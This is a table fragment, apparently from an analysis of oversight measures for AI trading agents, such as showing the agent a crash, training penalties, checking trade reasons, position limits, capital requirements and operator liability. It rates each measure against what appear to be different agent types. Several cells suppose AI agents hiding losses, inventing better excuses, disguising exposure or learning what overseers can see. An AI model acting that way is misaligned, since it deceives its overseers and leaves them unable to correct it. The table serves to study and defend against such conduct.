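| Showing the agent the crash, in data or in words | Often works; harm: may turn a self-interested agent into a deliberate one | Makes ignorance harder to maintain | Little effect | Harm: reveals what the overseer can see |
| Training penalty on losses | Works if training includes the crash; harm: otherwise favours hidden losses | The same | Works if the penalty is large enough | Harm: may teach it to hide losses |
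| Checking the reasons for a trade | Finds bad arguments but can miss the crash | May find that the analysis is thin | Little effect | Harm: may teach it better excuses |
| Paying an AI that is cautious about its own resources | Harm: favours smooth records | Harm: the same, if it doesn't look | Deters if a crash stops its pay | Deters if a crash stops its pay |
| Position limits | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the loss, unless it moves the exposure |
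| Capital requirements | Make the exposure less profitable and absorb some of the loss | The same | The same | The same, unless it disguises the exposure |
| Operator liability | Gives the operator a reason to look | The same | Makes the operator bear the loss, if it can pay | The same, if investigators can trace the loss |
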